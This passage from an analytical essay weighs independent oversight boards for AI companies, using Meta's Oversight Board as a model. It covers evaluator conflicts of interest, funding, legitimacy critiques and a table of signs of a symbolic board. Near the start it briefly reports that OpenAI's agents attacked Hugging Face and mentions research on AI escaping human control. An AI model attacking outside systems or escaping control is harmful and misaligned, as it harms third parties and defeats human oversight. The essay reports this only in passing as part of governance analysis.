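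Another reply is that the ties have not prevented critical work. METR helped expose how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it disputed Anthropic's view of how close its models were to a warning threshold. Hedley also helped organise Not For Private Gain, one of the most persistent critics of OpenAI's restructuring. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits.

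These examples suggest that the evaluators are not simply lenient, but their shared background could still bias which dangers they look for. Funders who worry most about AI escaping human control will tend to support evaluators who study that problem, which may leave fewer people to examine discrimination or harm to children. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses the prediction that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, would probably consider this a distortion too.

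Traditional auditors also have conflicts of interest, so a board could not avoid the problem by hiring them instead. It could limit the problem by publishing each reviewer's ties and never relying on a single evaluator for a serious finding. It could also pay evaluators from the trust and reject any that gets more than, say, a fifth of its income from people with large investments in the company under review. At present that rule might exclude some of the best evaluators, so a board would probably have to phase it in.

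### Why companies create boards or refuse them

Facebook created its board when the company was in serious trouble. Aswad, Carozza and two colleagues, all co-chairs of the board, recall in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that people did not trust the company to protect users' rights. Companies that declined to create boards told Klonick they felt less pressure over their reputations, which fits this account.

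If companies accept oversight mainly to repair their reputations, they will value it less once the crisis passes. This could explain Meta's waning support, but there are other possible explanations. Platformer reported that Meta was cutting costs to pay for AI infrastructure, and the company has also moved away from the kind of content moderation that the board was created to review.

Besides responding to public pressure, a company may want to reassure regulators or investors. In the board's 2023 annual report, Neal argued that accepting independent oversight shows regulators that a company takes content moderation seriously. The founding board member writing in Just Security appeals to investors, citing a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal structures for managing social risks had less volatile share prices. This is weak evidence that a board would calm investors,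 since stable companies may be more likely to build such structures.

An AI company is most likely to agree to a board soon after an embarrassing incident, when it has the most to gain from looking accountable. The people negotiating the charter should get the board's funding and powers in writing then. They should be wary of a pilot that the company promises to expand later, because the company may have less reason to expand it by then.

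### Does a private board shield the company?

The most fundamental objection is that a company should not create its own judge. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* calls Meta's board "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". The board interprets human rights law that governments wrote, though no government has asked it to. On this view, its careful, court-like opinions make Meta's private power over speech look more legitimate than it is.

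Critics also fear that a board delays regulation. A company under pressure could tell legislators that independent experts are already watching it. Legislators have little time and many other problems, so they might drop or weaken a bill. The company would then avoid tighter rules, and it could later cut the board's funding.

Members of the board accept part of this criticism. Yoshino and Lemos write that legislation is necessary but slow, and that companies move on to a new generation of technology before lawmakers have dealt with the last one. They want boards in addition to laws. The founding member who wrote in Just Security admits that the board's dependence on Meta's money is a weakness and that Meta chose many of the first members, including her. She maintains that the money has not compromised the board's independence and points out that she has publicly condemned Meta's retreat from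 content moderation. Aswad and colleagues also cite the members' protection from dismissal.

These answers deal well with the charge that board members just do what Meta wants. They are less convincing on whether Meta benefits from having a board that people take seriously, because independent members protect the company from criticism better than obedient ones would.

The history of regulation gives only limited support to the claim that the board delayed legislation. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act, a broad law on online platforms, in 2022, when the board was nearly two years old. The law provides for outside bodies to settle users' disputes with platforms, and the board's trust paid to set one up. Congress has passed no comparable law, but it has failed to regulate technology companies for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the board was one of them.

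A board that checks an AI company's compliance is easier to justify than Meta's board. Meta's board decides which posts may stay up, and many people think such questions about speech belong to courts or legislatures. A board that finds a company skipped a test it had promised to run only holds the company to its word, which hardly requires a public mandate. A similar objection would apply if the board started to decide how much risk society should accept. Its members could advise on that question, but they would have no authority to settle it for everyone else.

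An article in Just Security suggests replacing a single company's money with an industry-wide fund, modelled on the American fund that extends telephone and internet service to poor and rural areas. That would reduce each company's influence. But telecommunications companies contribute to the American fund because the law requires it. A voluntary version would depend on the companies being overseen deciding each year to keep paying, so the article's best solution to the funding problem probably needs the legislation that critics fear a board would delay.

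A charter could reduce the risk more simply by barring the company from citing the board as a reason to reject a law, and by letting members testify to legislators without the company's approval. She also wants Meta's oversight board to present its annual report directly to the company's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting. Investors would then hear about broken promises from the board rather than from the managers who broke them.

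### Signs to look for

Outsiders can check most of the following signs in public documents. One sign alone is weak evidence, since a working board may have a poor year. Several at once, over two or three years, are reason to doubt that the board still affects what the company does.

| What to check | A working board | A symbolic board |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The trust already holds several years' costs | The company decides on each payment while the board reviews its conduct |
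| Source of cases | Employees, evaluators and the board's own staff bring many of the important ones | Nearly all serious cases need the company's referral, and referrals are falling |
| Major policy changes | The company consults the board beforehand | The board learns of them from the news |
| Stated plans | The company sometimes does something different from what it had planned | The company's plans never change after a ruling |
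| Unwelcome rulings | The company carries them out even when they are expensive | The company complies only when it costs little |
| Proof of change | The board publishes evidence that it has checked | The board repeats the company's assurances |
| Work for other companies | The board can accept it without the founder's consent | The founder can block it |
| Resignations | Members who leave can explain why | Confidentiality agreements keep them quiet |
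| New laws | Members testify freely, even in favour of strict rules | The company cites the board as a reason not to legislate |

Meta's Oversight Board has a mixed record on these signs. Meta carries out the board's rulings, the board checks for proof that its recommendations have led to changes, and its members criticise the company openly. But Meta is the board's only funder, refers fewer cases to it than before, did not consult it on the policy changes of January 2025 and has not agreed to let it work for AI companies.

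A board's authority is hardest to fake when the company follows rulings that hurt its business. Meta's board has rarely been able to test this kind of compliance through rulings on single posts. An AI board could test it with its first serious ruling if it told a company to postpone a launch and repeat a safety evaluation while a competitor released its own model.
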